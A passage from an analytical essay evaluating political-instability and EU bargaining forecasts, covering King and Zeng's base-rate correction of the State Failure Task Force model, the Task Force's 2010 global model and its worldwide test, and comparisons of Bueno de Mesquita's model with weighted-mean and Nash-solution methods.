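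Goldstone and colleagues describe how the matching worked in the 2010 version. For example, if instability began in a sub-Saharan African country in 1969, they randomly picked three controls from countries in the same region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They compared the four countries as they were in 1967, two years before the onset. Matching by region and year keeps a model from doing well just by predicting more onsets in African countries than in European ones. The full sample had 117 onsets and 351 controls.

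So a quarter of the cases in the sample were onsets. Among all country-years, the share was 1.9 per cent.

The standard way to analyse such a sample is logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The program sets the weights using only the sample. If a quarter of the sample's cases are onsets, the model's probabilities will average 25 per cent, and they will still do so when someone applies the model to a world in which fewer than one country in fifty is about to fail.

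The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, which are the number of onsets divided by the number of quiet cases. Take 1,000 country-years at the true rate. They contain 19 onsets and 981 quiet cases. A case-control sample keeps all 19 onsets but only 57 of the quiet cases, or one in about 17. For any type of country, the sample therefore has the right number of onsets and about a seventeenth of the quiet cases that should be set against them, so the odds come out about 17 times too high. The correction reverses this:

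$$\text{true odds} = \text{stated odds} \times \frac{\tau/(1-\tau)}{\bar{y}/(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here *τ* is the true share of onsets (0.019) and *ȳ* is their share in the sample (0.25), so the fraction is 0.058. A stated probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.058. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 5.5 per cent.

| Stated probability | Corrected probability |
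|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 85% |

A country that the uncorrected model gives a 25 per cent risk of failure faces only the average risk for all countries. The model would give a figure of almost 95 per cent for a country that was as likely to fail as not.

In a logistic regression, the correction only subtracts one number from the constant, in this example 2.85 (the natural logarithm of 17.2). It doesn't change the weights on the variables or the ranking of countries by risk.

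This may help explain why able researchers left the correction out. A medical case-control study usually aims to measure how much a factor such as smoking raises the odds of a disease, and the constant doesn't matter for that. It matters only when someone uses the model to estimate how likely the event is, as a forecaster does.

### What King and Zeng found

King and Zeng called their article "the first independent scholarly evaluation" of the Task Force's work. They concentrated on the global model, which was meant to cover all countries and all kinds of failure. Much of their recalculation required only the numbers in the 1998 report. They also repeated it with a newer version of the data, and the results changed very little.

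King gave two of the corrected forecasts in his blog post. The Task Force had put the probability of failure in Brazil at 72 per cent, but the correct reading of its model was 11 per cent. For Somalia, it had stated 45 per cent, and the corrected figure was 4 per cent. King and Zeng wrote that all the country-year predictions were highly biased and that readers could correct the others with a hand calculator.

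The correction does not make the forecasts good. Even in the corrected figures, the model rated Brazil as more than twice as likely to fail as Somalia, which King and Zeng cite in their opening sentence as an example of state failure. King does not date the two forecasts, which makes them harder to judge, because a 4 per cent risk for Somalia would be badly wrong just before its collapse but quite reasonable ten years earlier.

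The damage depended on how officials used the numbers. An official who wanted a list of the twenty countries most at risk would have got the same list either way. But an official deciding whether to move money or staff would have thought Brazil was more likely than not to fail, when the model actually implied that it probably would not.

The uncorrected probabilities also distorted conclusions about causes. If a change of regime raises a country's stated risk from 50 to 75 per cent, the risk seems to have grown by 25 percentage points, or by half. According to the table of corrections, it rose from 5.5 to 15 per cent, an increase of about 9 points that nearly tripled the risk. At the top of the scale, the stated probabilities understate the increase in percentage points. A stated rise of 9 points, from 90 to 99 per cent, corresponds to a corrected rise of 51 points, from 34 to 85. This is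 one way to understand King and Zeng's complaint that the Task Force's causal inferences were biased "in unpredictable directions".

The Task Force told King and Zeng that it had sometimes calculated relative risks (how many times more likely failure becomes) from odds ratios, which need no correction. In the regime example, the odds triple both before and after the correction, and three is fairly close to the true increase in risk. King and Zeng acknowledged in a footnote that if the Task Force had used this shortcut in its reports, some of its estimates were better than their article indicated. They added that none of the Task Force's publications mentioned the shortcut, and that the shortcut could not fix comparisons made directly from the stated probabilities.

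Finally, King and Zeng charged that the Task Force had exaggerated how well it could forecast. A case-control sample makes this easy, even by accident, because it leaves out most of the countries that could produce false alarms. In the first section's invented example, this omission alone raised precision from 7.5 to 57 per cent.

Another problem, at least in the design that the Task Force described in 2010, is that the controls had to be stable for seven years, including the four years after the observation. This rule was meant to exclude countries that had just come through a crisis or were about to enter one. Those are the hardest countries to classify, and a forecaster working in real time cannot exclude them, because nobody knows yet which countries will be stable for the next four years. Correcting for the base rate does not solve this problem. The solution is to test the model on every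 country, which the Task Force eventually did.

The 1998 report also set a cut-off of 0.26 for its warnings. If that figure were a true probability, the cut-off would suit someone who thinks a missed failure is about three times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng calculated that the true probability at this cut-off was only 1.6 per cent, which implies that a missed failure is 60 times as bad. That ratio may well be sensible for a genocide, but as far as King and Zeng could tell, the Task Force may have meant to use three. If so, its warnings reflected a weighting of missed failures against false alarms that neither its members nor the officials they advised had chosen.

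### The data and the new forecasts

King and Zeng praised the Task Force's data as strongly as they criticised its forecasts, calling it "the best and most carefully collected data on state failure to date". King was still recommending the data set to readers four years later, and other political scientists used it in their own studies. King and Zeng also said that the corrections were easy to make but had very large effects.

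This verdict is more favourable than the size of the errors might suggest, but anyone with the published tables could correct the probabilities in an afternoon. A team had spent several years deciding whether each country had been stable since 1955 and finding its infant mortality and trade figures. If that work had been careless, a reviewer could not have fixed it so easily, even if the statistics had been perfect.

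King and Zeng also found strong patterns in the data that they thought might help explain why states fail. They treated infant mortality as a sign of how much a government does for its people. They noted that Cuba's health minister chaired a separate meeting about every infant who died, and that the country's infant mortality rate was lower than that of the United States. They allowed for exceptions such as Ghana, where outside programmes may have reduced infant deaths without much help from the government.

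They then used the same data to build their own forecasting model. Apart from the correction, their main change was to replace logistic regression with neural networks, programs that can learn more complicated patterns. In a simple logistic regression, each variable has one fixed weight, so high infant mortality multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount in a dictatorship as in a democracy. In their summary of the Task Force's 1998 findings in *ECSP Report 5*, Lietzmann, Vest and colleagues had already stressed that the most important insights came from interactions among the variables. A neural network can find such interactions without researchers specifying them in advance.

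The number of possible patterns grows very quickly as variables are added. King and Zeng noted that ten variables with ten categories each can combine in ten billion ways. A simple regression reduces all of these to eleven numbers, an assumption they called "stunningly strong". But a network flexible enough to fit any pattern will also fit accidents of the data, and there were few onsets to learn from. They therefore combined the results of thirteen fairly smooth networks, which they called a committee. They also added a few variables and filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which uses several plausible values for each missing number to account for uncertainty.

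They reported that the new model forecast better than the corrected version of the Task Force's model at every cut-off, however a user weighed missed failures against false alarms. Each change helped, and all of them were needed for the new model to do better at every cut-off. They ranked the correction for the base rate, which needed only a calculator, as the most important, followed by the neural networks and the committee, and then the imputation.

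King and Zeng claimed to offer "the first accurate forecasts of state failure", while saying in the same sentence that such forecasting was still highly uncertain. Their claim deserves some of the scepticism they applied to the Task Force, because they tested their model on events that had already happened and chose the thirteen networks partly on the basis of preliminary analyses. If those analyses involved any of the years later used for testing, the comparison was biased in their favour. They published the details of all thirteen networks, including the random numbers used to start them, so that others could repeat the work.

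### How the Task Force responded

The Task Force sent King and Zeng written comments before their article appeared. Its public response appears in an article that Goldstone and colleagues published nine years later, which presented a much simpler model with four variables. This later article cites King and Zeng several times as authorities on method and never disputes their corrections.

Goldstone and colleagues cite King and Zeng in support of the case-control design, which King and Zeng had never opposed. King held that such a sample is valid if the researcher corrects for the sampling. Goldstone and colleagues also chose the number of controls following King and Zeng's advice that a sample should be large enough for sound statistics, but that onsets should make up at least a quarter of it. In a footnote, they warn that the model's scores "are not actual estimates of the risk of instability",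 and refer readers to King and Zeng for the correction that would make them so. They made this correction themselves when they needed actual risks to rank all the countries in the world.

The Task Force had therefore accepted the main criticism in practice. But its 2010 article does not mention that King and Zeng developed their argument by finding errors in the Task Force's reports, so someone who read only that article would think they had simply written a useful guide to statistical methods.

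The two groups disagreed about neural networks. Goldstone and colleagues found that neural networks did not predict onsets substantially better than simpler regressions. They contrast this with an earlier article by Nathaniel Beck, King and Zeng, in which neural networks had done well at predicting wars between countries. They do not discuss the more awkward comparison with King and Zeng's results on state failure itself.

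Both findings could be right. The Task Force's new model sorted governments into five types, and one type, partial democracies split into hostile factions, was far more unstable than the rest. Once a researcher has built such a pattern into the variables by hand, there is less left for a neural network to find. Goldstone and colleagues mention a similar idea from two other researchers, who suspected that such categories capture the abrupt steps that neural networks often find in data. But they do not report how well their neural networks did, and "substantially" does not rule out a small improvement. The Task Force preferred the regression, which is a reasonable choice when the gain is small and officials need to know why a country is on the list.

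### Why outsiders could check the work

King and Zeng were able to do the review because two members of the Task Force, Robert Bates and Monty Marshall, gave them a copy of the data. Bates had also suggested the project. The data recorded whether each country had failed in each year, not just for the cases in the Task Force's sample. A reviewer could therefore use it to test how well a model performs across all countries, most of which do not fail in a given year.

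The Task Force's use of unclassified sources also made the data easier to release, because no secret reports had to be removed first. Releasing the data still took some effort, and King and Zeng thank four lawyers from Harvard's legal office for their help. King put the data on his website, and the replication files are now in Harvard's public data archive.

The tables in the 1998 report were detailed enough for a reader to recalculate its probabilities without the raw data. If the report had given only a success rate, no outside reader could have discovered that Brazil's probability should have been 11 per cent instead of 72.

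King and Zeng state that they had no formal or informal relationship with the Task Force or the CIA, and their money came from the National Science Foundation and health organisations. They had some connection to the people they reviewed, since Bates also taught at Harvard. But unlike Stanley Feder, who had helped to make the bargaining model's forecasts, they had not helped to make the forecasts they reviewed. They also gave readers the means to check their conclusions.

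## The Task Force's global model and its test on 1995–2004

By 2005 the Task Force was circulating a new global model with only four variables. Goldstone and colleagues published it in 2010. They claimed "over 80% accuracy" in telling apart countries that would stay stable and countries that were two years away from instability. When they tested the model on almost every country, it caught 18 of 21 onsets of instability, but only about 7 per cent of its warnings came true.

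### Four variables

The most powerful of the four variables is the type of regime. It comes from Polity, a data set that rates every country's political institutions each year. Most researchers used Polity's 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Goldstone and colleagues instead sorted regimes into five types using two of the ratings behind that scale, one for how openly a country chooses its leader and one for how freely groups compete for influence.

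North Korea is a full autocracy and Costa Rica a full democracy. Partial autocracies, such as Jordan, lack either competition for the top office or the freedom to take part in politics. Partial democracies have competitive elections, but with some serious defect. They come in two types, with and without "factionalism", a winner-take-all struggle between blocs that refuse to compromise, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s.

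The other variables are infant mortality (relative to the world average that year), armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and severe state discrimination against a minority. The table shows how much each condition multiplies the odds of an onset two years later.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
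| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | Conflict in three or fewer | 22.0 |
| Infant mortality higher than in 75% of cases | Higher than in 25% of cases | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 |

These effects multiply. If the other two variables are equal, the odds of an onset are about 71 times as high in a partial democracy with factionalism and discrimination as in a full autocracy without discrimination. Some of the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of neighbouring conflicts runs from 3.4 to 142, because only 11 of the onsets happened in countries with so many neighbouring conflicts.

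### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Goldstone and colleagues developed the model on the case-control sample of 117 onsets and 351 stable controls. They drew the controls at random three times to make sure that the results did not depend on a single draw. The model then ranked the 468 country-years in each sample by risk, and the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the model misclassified about the same percentage of onsets as controls.

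In the sample the Task Force chose to print, the model correctly classified 80.3 per cent of the onsets (94 of 117) and 81.8 per cent of the controls (287 of 351). The other two samples gave nearly the same result. When the Task Force analysed civil wars and adverse regime changes separately, the model got about 80 per cent right for civil wars and about 88 per cent for adverse regime changes.

Balancing the two error rates stops a researcher from choosing whichever cut-off looks best, but it has little to do with what an official needs. In the real world there are about 50 quiet country-years for every onset, so an error rate of 20 per cent on both groups produces about 50 false alarms for every missed onset.

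The article is also confusing about which errors Goldstone and colleagues balanced. A later passage makes clear that they balanced the share of onsets and the share of controls that the model put in the wrong category. The methods section, however, defines the percentage of false positives as the share of countries above the cut-off that stay stable. On that definition, 80 per cent accuracy would mean that only one warning in five was false. But the model put 94 onsets and 64 controls above the cut-off, so about 40 per cent of its warnings were false, even in a sample where onsets made up a quarter of the cases.

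### Ranking the whole world

The worldwide test simulates an analyst making a forecast every year. Goldstone and colleagues first estimated the weights from sample data up to 1994 and used each country's 1993 figures to rank all countries by their risk of an onset in 1995. They then added the data for 1995, estimated the weights again, and ranked the countries for 1996 from their 1994 figures. They repeated this for each year up to 2004.

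They left out countries that had fewer than half a million people, were less than two years old, or were already in an episode of instability. That left 1,246 country-years, or about 125 countries a year. They counted the top fifth of each year's ranking as warnings.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (top fifth) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

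Recall was 86 per cent. Precision was 7.2 per cent (18 of 251 warnings), or about 13 false alarms for every correct warning. The base rate was 1.7 per cent, so an onset was about four times as likely in a country with a warning as in the average country. Only 0.3 per cent of countries without a warning had an onset.

This is better than chance, since 251 warnings assigned at random would have caught about four onsets. But with only 21 onsets, the recall is uncertain. Even if the onsets were independent of one another, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 64 to 97 per cent.

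The model classified 81 per cent of all cases correctly, whereas never predicting an onset would have been correct in 98 per cent. Goldstone and colleagues don't use this measure. They report that the model correctly classified 86 per cent of onsets and 81 per cent of the countries that stayed stable, and conclude that it performed as well on worldwide data as on the matched samples.

But the 81 per cent follows almost entirely from the decision to warn about a fifth of the world. Onsets are so rare that nearly all the countries in any fifth will have none. The model would have got 79.5 per cent of the country-years without an onset right if the top fifth had contained none of the 21 onsets, and 81.2 per cent if it had contained all of them. Ranking the countries alphabetically would have scored about 80 per cent. The only evidence of the model's skill is that the top fifth contained 18 of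 the 21 onsets.

### From 87 per cent to 11

Goldstone and colleagues had also checked how often instability followed at each level of risk in the matched samples. In the highest-risk tenth, 87 per cent of the country-years had an onset two years later. In the worldwide test, the highest-risk tenth contained 14 of the 21 onsets. That tenth was about 125 of the 1,246 country-years, so about 11 per cent of them had an onset two years later.

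Much of the gap comes from the base rate, which King and Zeng had already shown how to correct for. The top tenth of a matched sample contains 47 country-years, about 41 onsets and 6 controls. Each control represents roughly 17 quiet country-years, so the six represent about 105. Counting those lowers the onset rate from 87 to 28 per cent.

Most of the remaining drop probably comes from the meaning of "top tenth". Those 41 onsets and 105 quiet cases would be only 2 or 3 per cent of all country-years. A tenth of the whole world is a much bigger group and includes many countries with lower scores.

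Another result in the article fits the lower figure. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the highest-risk tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. At a risk of 11 per cent a year, about 45 per cent would have an onset within five years and 70 per cent within ten. The match is partly coincidence, because countries move in and out of the top tenth. But if 87 per cent of them had been two years away from an onset, very few would have gone five years without one.

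### How new the test cases were

Goldstone and colleagues ask how well an analyst would have done with "this model in hand in 1994", but no analyst could have had it then, because they chose the four variables and the five regime types for their accuracy on samples that ran to 2003. They also tried other measures of conflict in neighbouring countries, including other thresholds, and kept "four or more" because it gave the most accurate model. Re-estimating the weights each year keeps later events from influencing the weights, but those events had already influenced the choice of variables, a problem Ward's team would call second-order overfitting.

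Of the 21 onsets in the test, 17 were already in the data when the Task Force was choosing its model. The Task Force defends the test by pointing out that four-fifths of the country-years had not been in the samples used to build the model, but nearly all of those country-years had no onset.

Only four onsets were new to the Task Force, which had added them when it updated its list of episodes: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model had put three of the four in its top fifth. A random ranking would do that well only about 3 per cent of the time, so the result is some evidence that the model has predictive skill. But with only four cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

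The weights also have a smaller problem. Controls had to stay stable for four more years, so the sample up to 1994 already contained information about which countries would remain stable until at least 1996. An analyst at the time would not have had that information. This probably made little difference because so few controls were affected.

The choice of variables also affects the comparison with Fearon and Laitin's model of civil war. On nearly the same matched samples, a model using their variables correctly classified about 71 per cent of both onsets and controls. It missed 32 onsets on average, compared with 21 for the Task Force's model. But Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their variables because those variables predicted these cases well two years ahead, while Fearon and Laitin had not chosen theirs that way.

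The worldwide test did not compare the model with any other forecasting method, not even a ranking by infant mortality alone. However, Goldstone and colleagues put their data, their program and lists of the model's hits and misses online, so other researchers could run such comparisons. Later studies examined how the model performed after 2004.

### Violence inside the factionalism rating

The political scientist James Vreeland raised a different objection in *The effect of political regime on civil war* (2008). He questioned an earlier finding that regimes in the middle of the Polity scale are more prone to civil war than full democracies or dictatorships. Polity's instructions, he pointed out, describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and add that extreme cases may involve civil war. When he removed the ratings that include this category from the scale,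 the link disappeared. He argued that the earlier finding mostly showed that political violence goes together with civil war.

The Task Force's model was open to the same criticism, because its strongest predictor uses the factional category directly. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to the model. They reasoned that if factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should shrink. The effect hardly changed, and neither did the model's accuracy, so they concluded that the rating captures a polarised relationship among political elites.

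The reply is good evidence that the rating reflects more than recorded unrest, but it isn't conclusive. Controlling for a crude measure of violence removes only part of violence's influence, and a Polity rater who reads about a country in detail may notice fighting that the other measures miss.

Vreeland's objection also weakens an explanation more than it weakens a forecast. A forecaster can use low-level violence as a warning sign if it was recorded before the forecast. Such a warning is valid, though less impressive because the embassy may have noticed the fighting too.

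Monty Marshall, who co-authored both the model and the Polity data, later studied factionalism with Benjamin Cole. Their *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (2023) reports that nearly two-thirds of factional periods since 1955 led to an onset of instability. The link is partly true by definition, because Marshall and Cole also count periods when central authority has collapsed as factional, and the Task Force counts such a collapse as a kind of instability. Factional periods also last about eight years on average, so factionalism is a poor guide to when instability will begin.

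Hindsight is a more serious worry for a forecaster. Someone who rates a country's politics years later, knowing that a war followed, may find it easier to see factionalism. Goldstone and colleagues do not report whether they used the ratings available at the time of each imagined forecast.

In the 2008 report that he wrote alone, Goldstone explains that the model predicted stability in Thailand before the military coup of 2006. It was using data for 2005, when Polity still rated the country a full democracy. Yet the 2010 article gives Thailand before the coup as an example of factionalism. The factionalism was clear in retrospect, but the rating available to forecasters before the coup did not show it.

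### "A proven record of accuracy"

Goldstone wrote that report for the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded and funds. The report was meant to help officials decide what to do when a statistical model and a country expert disagree. The institute's summary of it cites "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent" and mentions that some people had asked whether such models should replace traditional analysis.

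He thought they should not, and recommended using both. But he gave the model more weight because it was the only one known to have "a proven record of accuracy on global historical data". If the model predicted trouble and the expert did not, he wanted a very thorough argument from the expert before losing confidence in the model. GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, repeated the claim of a proven record in its summary of the report.

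His advice was firmest about countries in the top tenth. He wrote that roughly 90 per cent of them had a crisis within two years, so analysts should begin by accepting the model's forecast. That figure comes from the matched samples, in which onsets made up a quarter of the cases. The caption of his chart mentions the control sets, but the report never gives that proportion. In the worldwide test, predicting stability for every country in the top tenth would have been correct about 89 per cent of the time.

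Goldstone also calculated how much an official gains when the model and an expert agree. If each is 80 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). He concluded that when both predict instability, they will be right 96 per cent of the time.

This leaves out the base rate. In the first section's example of 1,000 country-years with 20 onsets, the two forecasters would jointly warn of about 13 onsets (64 per cent of 20) and jointly give false alarms in about 39 of the 980 quiet cases (4 per cent). A joint warning would therefore be right about 25 per cent of the time. Agreement helps a great deal, as he argued, because a single forecaster's warning would be right only 7.5 per cent of the time. But an official who believed the 96 per cent figure would be almost certain an onset was coming when the chance was about one in four.

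He had a better case for asking experts to give numbers, so that an analyst who calls the risk "substantial" has to say whether that means 50 per cent or 80.

### What the ranking is good for

The worldwide test shows how a user's results would have varied with the length of the list they watched. The numbers of warnings and false alarms are approximate except in the second and last rows.

| Countries watched | Warnings over ten years | Onsets caught | False alarms | Precision |
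|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 125 | 14 | 111 | 11% |
| Top fifth | 251 | 18 | 233 | 7% |
| Top two-fifths | 498 | 19 | 479 | 4% |
| Top three-fifths | 748 | 21 | 727 | 3% |
| All | 1,246 | 21 | 1,225 | 1.7% |

The model ranked countries well by risk. If each onset fell in the middle of its group, the AUC would be about 0.88, meaning that about 88 per cent of the time, a country about to have an onset would rank above one that was not.

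The bottom of the ranking may be the most useful part. The lowest two-fifths, about 500 country-years, had no onsets, whereas a random ranking would have placed about eight there. An agency with few analysts could have watched these countries less closely for new instability.

The top of the ranking would have given the agency a list of about 25 countries a year to watch instead of 125, few enough for extra reporting or a review of evacuation plans. The number of false alarms makes the list look a little worse than it was, because a warning counts as correct only if the onset comes in the forecast year. A country listed for six years, with civil war starting in the sixth, adds one correct warning and five false alarms.

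However, the model could do little to help an official predict which year instability would begin. When Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before each onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75 per cent, and data from one year before improved it only slightly. Since the model did almost as well four years ahead, it was mostly identifying fragile countries.

A warning also doesn't indicate what kind of trouble to expect. Goldstone writes that in 2002 the model predicted instability in Iran. The Bush administration was hoping for a popular movement against the clerics, but in 2004 the clerics disqualified reformist candidates and tightened their hold on power. The Task Force counted the forecast as correct, but an official who had prepared for an uprising would have prepared for the wrong event.

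Jay Ulfelder, another co-author and the Task Force's research director, later helped compare several statistical techniques in a forecasting tournament. *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes him as reporting that the tools were generally good at separating high-risk from low-risk cases, "but none was very precise". Most techniques gave similar forecasts from the same data and theory, so a more sophisticated one was unlikely to remove many of the false alarms.

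Extending the list from the top tenth to the top fifth would have caught four more onsets but added about 122 false alarms, or about 30 for each extra onset caught. The longer list is therefore useful only to someone who thinks a missed onset is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

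## The bargaining model against simpler methods on European Union decisions, 1994–2011

The Task Force never compared its model with a simpler method in its worldwide test. Researchers studying the European Union did make such a comparison for Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model. They gave several methods the same expert estimates and scored them on the same outcomes, so a method's poor score could not be blamed on harder questions, as it can be when forecasters choose their own cases. Anyone could also calculate the weighted mean from the shared estimates, which nobody could do for the CIA's forecasts.

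### The first comparison, 1994

In 1994 Bueno de Mesquita and Frans Stokman, of the University of Groningen, edited *European Community Decision Making*, a book that tested several models on decisions of the Council of Ministers, where member governments negotiate and vote on European laws. *Evidence with insight*, by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, reports that the bargaining model did as well as, or slightly better than, the weighted mean and a third method in that test. However, the set of decisions was small, and the differences were not statistically significant.

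One of the book's examples was a dispute over how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Scholz and colleagues reprint the estimates for all ten countries, grouped here by position. Each group's weight is its share of the total when each country's influence is multiplied by its salience.

| Countries | Preferred delay | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 4 years | 37% |
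| Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 7 years | 14% |
| United Kingdom, France, Italy | 10 years | 50% |

The weighted mean of these positions is 7.4 years. The model forecast 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were prepared to negotiate for slightly longer. The governments settled on 8.83. Both forecasts were within half a year of that, while the average was almost a year and a half too low, so simulating the bargaining seems to have improved the prediction in this case. But this is only one case, and authors rarely choose a worked example in which their model did badly.

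### How the larger test worked

Thomson, Stokman and a larger group of colleagues published a much bigger comparison, *The European Union Decides*, in 2006. They tested models on 66 proposals for European laws, which raised 162 disputed issues. These were everyday matters, such as the wording of health warnings on tobacco and the funding of student exchanges. In the chapter on method, *Research design*, Thomson and Stokman wrote that such a test needs enough cases of different kinds and a way to compare very different decisions.

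According to Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010), the researchers included a proposal only if the Council had discussed it between January 1999 and December 2000, the daily EU news service Agence Europe had mentioned it, and an expert had confirmed that it was at least mildly controversial. These rules excluded technical updates on which no government had taken a position.

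PhD students then interviewed more than 150 experts, for 100 minutes on average. Most were officials of the European Commission, the Council or the member states' missions in Brussels. Each expert identified the disputed issues in a proposal, put the two most extreme actors at 0 and 100, and placed the others in between. The experts also placed the final outcome on this scale and rated how important each issue was to each actor. The researchers gave all actors equal influence when a decision had to be unanimous. For other decisions, they measured influence with the Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on how often an actor's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

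Only 20 of the 162 scales measured a real quantity, such as a sum of money. On 109 issues the experts judged how far apart a set of ranked options were, and on the other 33 the actors held only the two extreme positions. Bueno de Mesquita noticed that three-quarters of the recorded outcomes were multiples of ten, which suggests that the experts used the scale rather crudely. A difference of less than a point between two methods is therefore very weak evidence that one is more accurate.

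Hindsight is a bigger worry, because an expert who knew the result might unintentionally give the winners a higher salience, which would pull the weighted mean towards the right answer. Schneider and colleagues write that "in the ideal case" experts were interviewed before the final decision, so that they could not adjust their account to fit it, and a follow-up interview supplied the outcome. They don't say how many interviews met this ideal. The estimates also describe actors' positions shortly before the Council adopted its common position, when much of the negotiating was over. All the methods used the same estimates, so these problems matter less for ranking the methods than for judging how accurate any method would be early in a live negotiation.

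### An average that was hard to beat

Christopher Achen of Princeton, one of the book's editors, compared the models' errors and concluded that the weighted mean did about as well as any of the more complex models, or better. In the book's closing chapter, Schneider and colleagues named it the best predictor. The models that relied most on formal rules, such as who makes the first proposal and how many votes it needs, did worst. Bueno de Mesquita's model did only slightly better than those and much worse than the weighted mean. Schneider and colleagues attributed his model's good results in 1994 to "statistical good fortune" in a small sample.

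The researchers who ran this comparison had their own preferred methods. Javier Arregui, Stokman and Thomson tested Bueno de Mesquita's model alongside a model of their own, in which governments trade concessions on different issues. Achen had supplied the theoretical case for the weighted mean. But Bueno de Mesquita later ran his old model on the same 162 issues himself, treating all actors as equally influential, and got a mean error of 30.2 points, against 22.5 for the weighted mean. A rival's mistake in running the program therefore can't explain why it did worse than the weighted mean.

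An error of 30 points is poor. Someone who answered 50 every time, without any expert estimates, would also miss by about 30 points on average. This assumes that the 33 two-sided issues each ended at one extreme or the other, for a miss of 50 points, and that outcomes on the remaining issues were evenly spread, for an average miss of 25 points.

The old model also did worse than its own starting point, the weighted median, which had a mean error of 28.2 on these issues. On average, simulating the bargaining moved the forecast further from the outcome.

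Why would a plain average do better? Achen showed that it approximates a standard result in game theory, the Nash bargaining solution. This is the settlement that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose that a failure of the talks would cost each actor *D*, and that a settlement at *x* costs an actor its salience *s* times the squared distance from its position. With influence *c* as an exponent, the solution is the *x* that maximises:

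$$\prod_i \left[D - s_i(x-x_i)^2\right]^{c_i}$$

If *D* is much larger than the loss from any settlement, this is nearly the same as minimising the sum of *c<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>*(*x* − *x<sub>i</sub>*)², and the weighted mean is the *x* that minimises it. We would therefore expect negotiators to settle near the weighted mean if they all badly want a deal and make concessions to everyone, with larger ones for powerful actors who care a lot.

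Schneider and colleagues think EU officials behave much like this. Officials prefer unanimity even when a majority could legally outvote the rest, because they may need today's opponent as an ally next month. The chapter repeats a story from Dutch diplomats that in December 2004, when Cyprus was holding up an agreement to open talks with Turkey, President Chirac of France told the Cypriot leader, "This is not the way we do business in the EU".

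The choice of cases may also have favored the average. The researchers included only proposals that ended in a decision, leaving out those that the Commission withdrew or the governments failed to settle in time. Threats and deadlock may have been more common in the excluded cases, and the researchers concede in the closing chapter that excluding them may have made EU decision-making look more consensual than it is.

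### Different scores, different winners

In 2010 Schneider and colleagues tested four versions of the Nash solution on the same 162 issues, with the median position as a baseline. The simplest version uses only the actors' positions. The others add voting power, salience, or the pressure a government faces from its national parliament.

| Method | Mean error | Exactly right | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
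| Nash, with salience | 19.5 | 31 | 73 |
| Nash, positions only | 21.0 | 33 | 70 |
| Nash, with parliaments | 22.9 | 29 | 63 |
| Nash, with voting power | 25.5 | 58 | 74 |
| Median position | 27.2 | 54 | 63 |

The version with salience has the lowest mean error of any method that either team of modellers tried on these issues in 2010 and 2011, but the version with voting power was exactly right almost twice as often. The version with voting power tends to back one side's position, so it is often either exactly right or badly wrong, while a forecast of a compromise is seldom exact or far off. Stanley Feder's two standards at the CIA could also have favoured different methods, since one method might hit the bull's eye more often while another made smaller errors. Anyone who chooses between such standards after seeing the results can therefore choose which method wins.

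The positions-only version had a mean error 1.5 points smaller than the 22.5 points that Bueno de Mesquita calculated for the weighted mean, even though the weighted mean also used salience. This difference is weak evidence because the two figures come from separate calculations and the 2010 article did not test the weighted mean. Still, it suggests that most of the accuracy came from knowing the actors' positions.

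A low error is also weak evidence that a method describes the negotiations correctly. In the weighted mean, an actor who cares more about an issue gets more of what it wants. Schneider and colleagues interpret their best model to mean that an actor who cares more is more impatient for a deal and gives more away. Both accounts cannot be true of the same negotiations, but the two methods' errors are only three points apart.

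Any advice from Bueno de Mesquita's model on how to change an outcome depends on the simulated bargaining being right. If including the bargaining makes the forecasts worse, clients have less reason to trust that advice.

### Bueno de Mesquita's new model

By 2011 Bueno de Mesquita had built a new model, and he tested it on the same European data. The model takes a fourth estimate, called resolve, on which a higher score means more flexibility. An actor that will accept no compromise scores 0, and one that will accept any agreement scores 100.

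As before, the program works through the actors in pairs. Neither actor knows whether the other is a hawk, who would rather use pressure, despite the losses it causes, than compromise, or a dove. Neither knows whether the other would fight back or give in under pressure. Each starts with even odds on both questions and revises them during the game using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The game stops when the actors as a group expect another round to leave them worse off.

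The model treats a proposal as credible if the other side can force the actor to give in, or if the share of the scale the actor is asked to move is smaller than the actor's resolve score. An actor with a score of 50 therefore has to consider an unforced demand to move 30 points, which an actor with a score of 20 can ignore. The forecast is the average of the credible proposals, weighted by influence times salience and smoothed over neighbouring rounds.

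The new model's forecast is therefore also a weighted mean, but of proposals rather than starting positions. It matched the ordinary weighted mean on 63 of the 162 issues.

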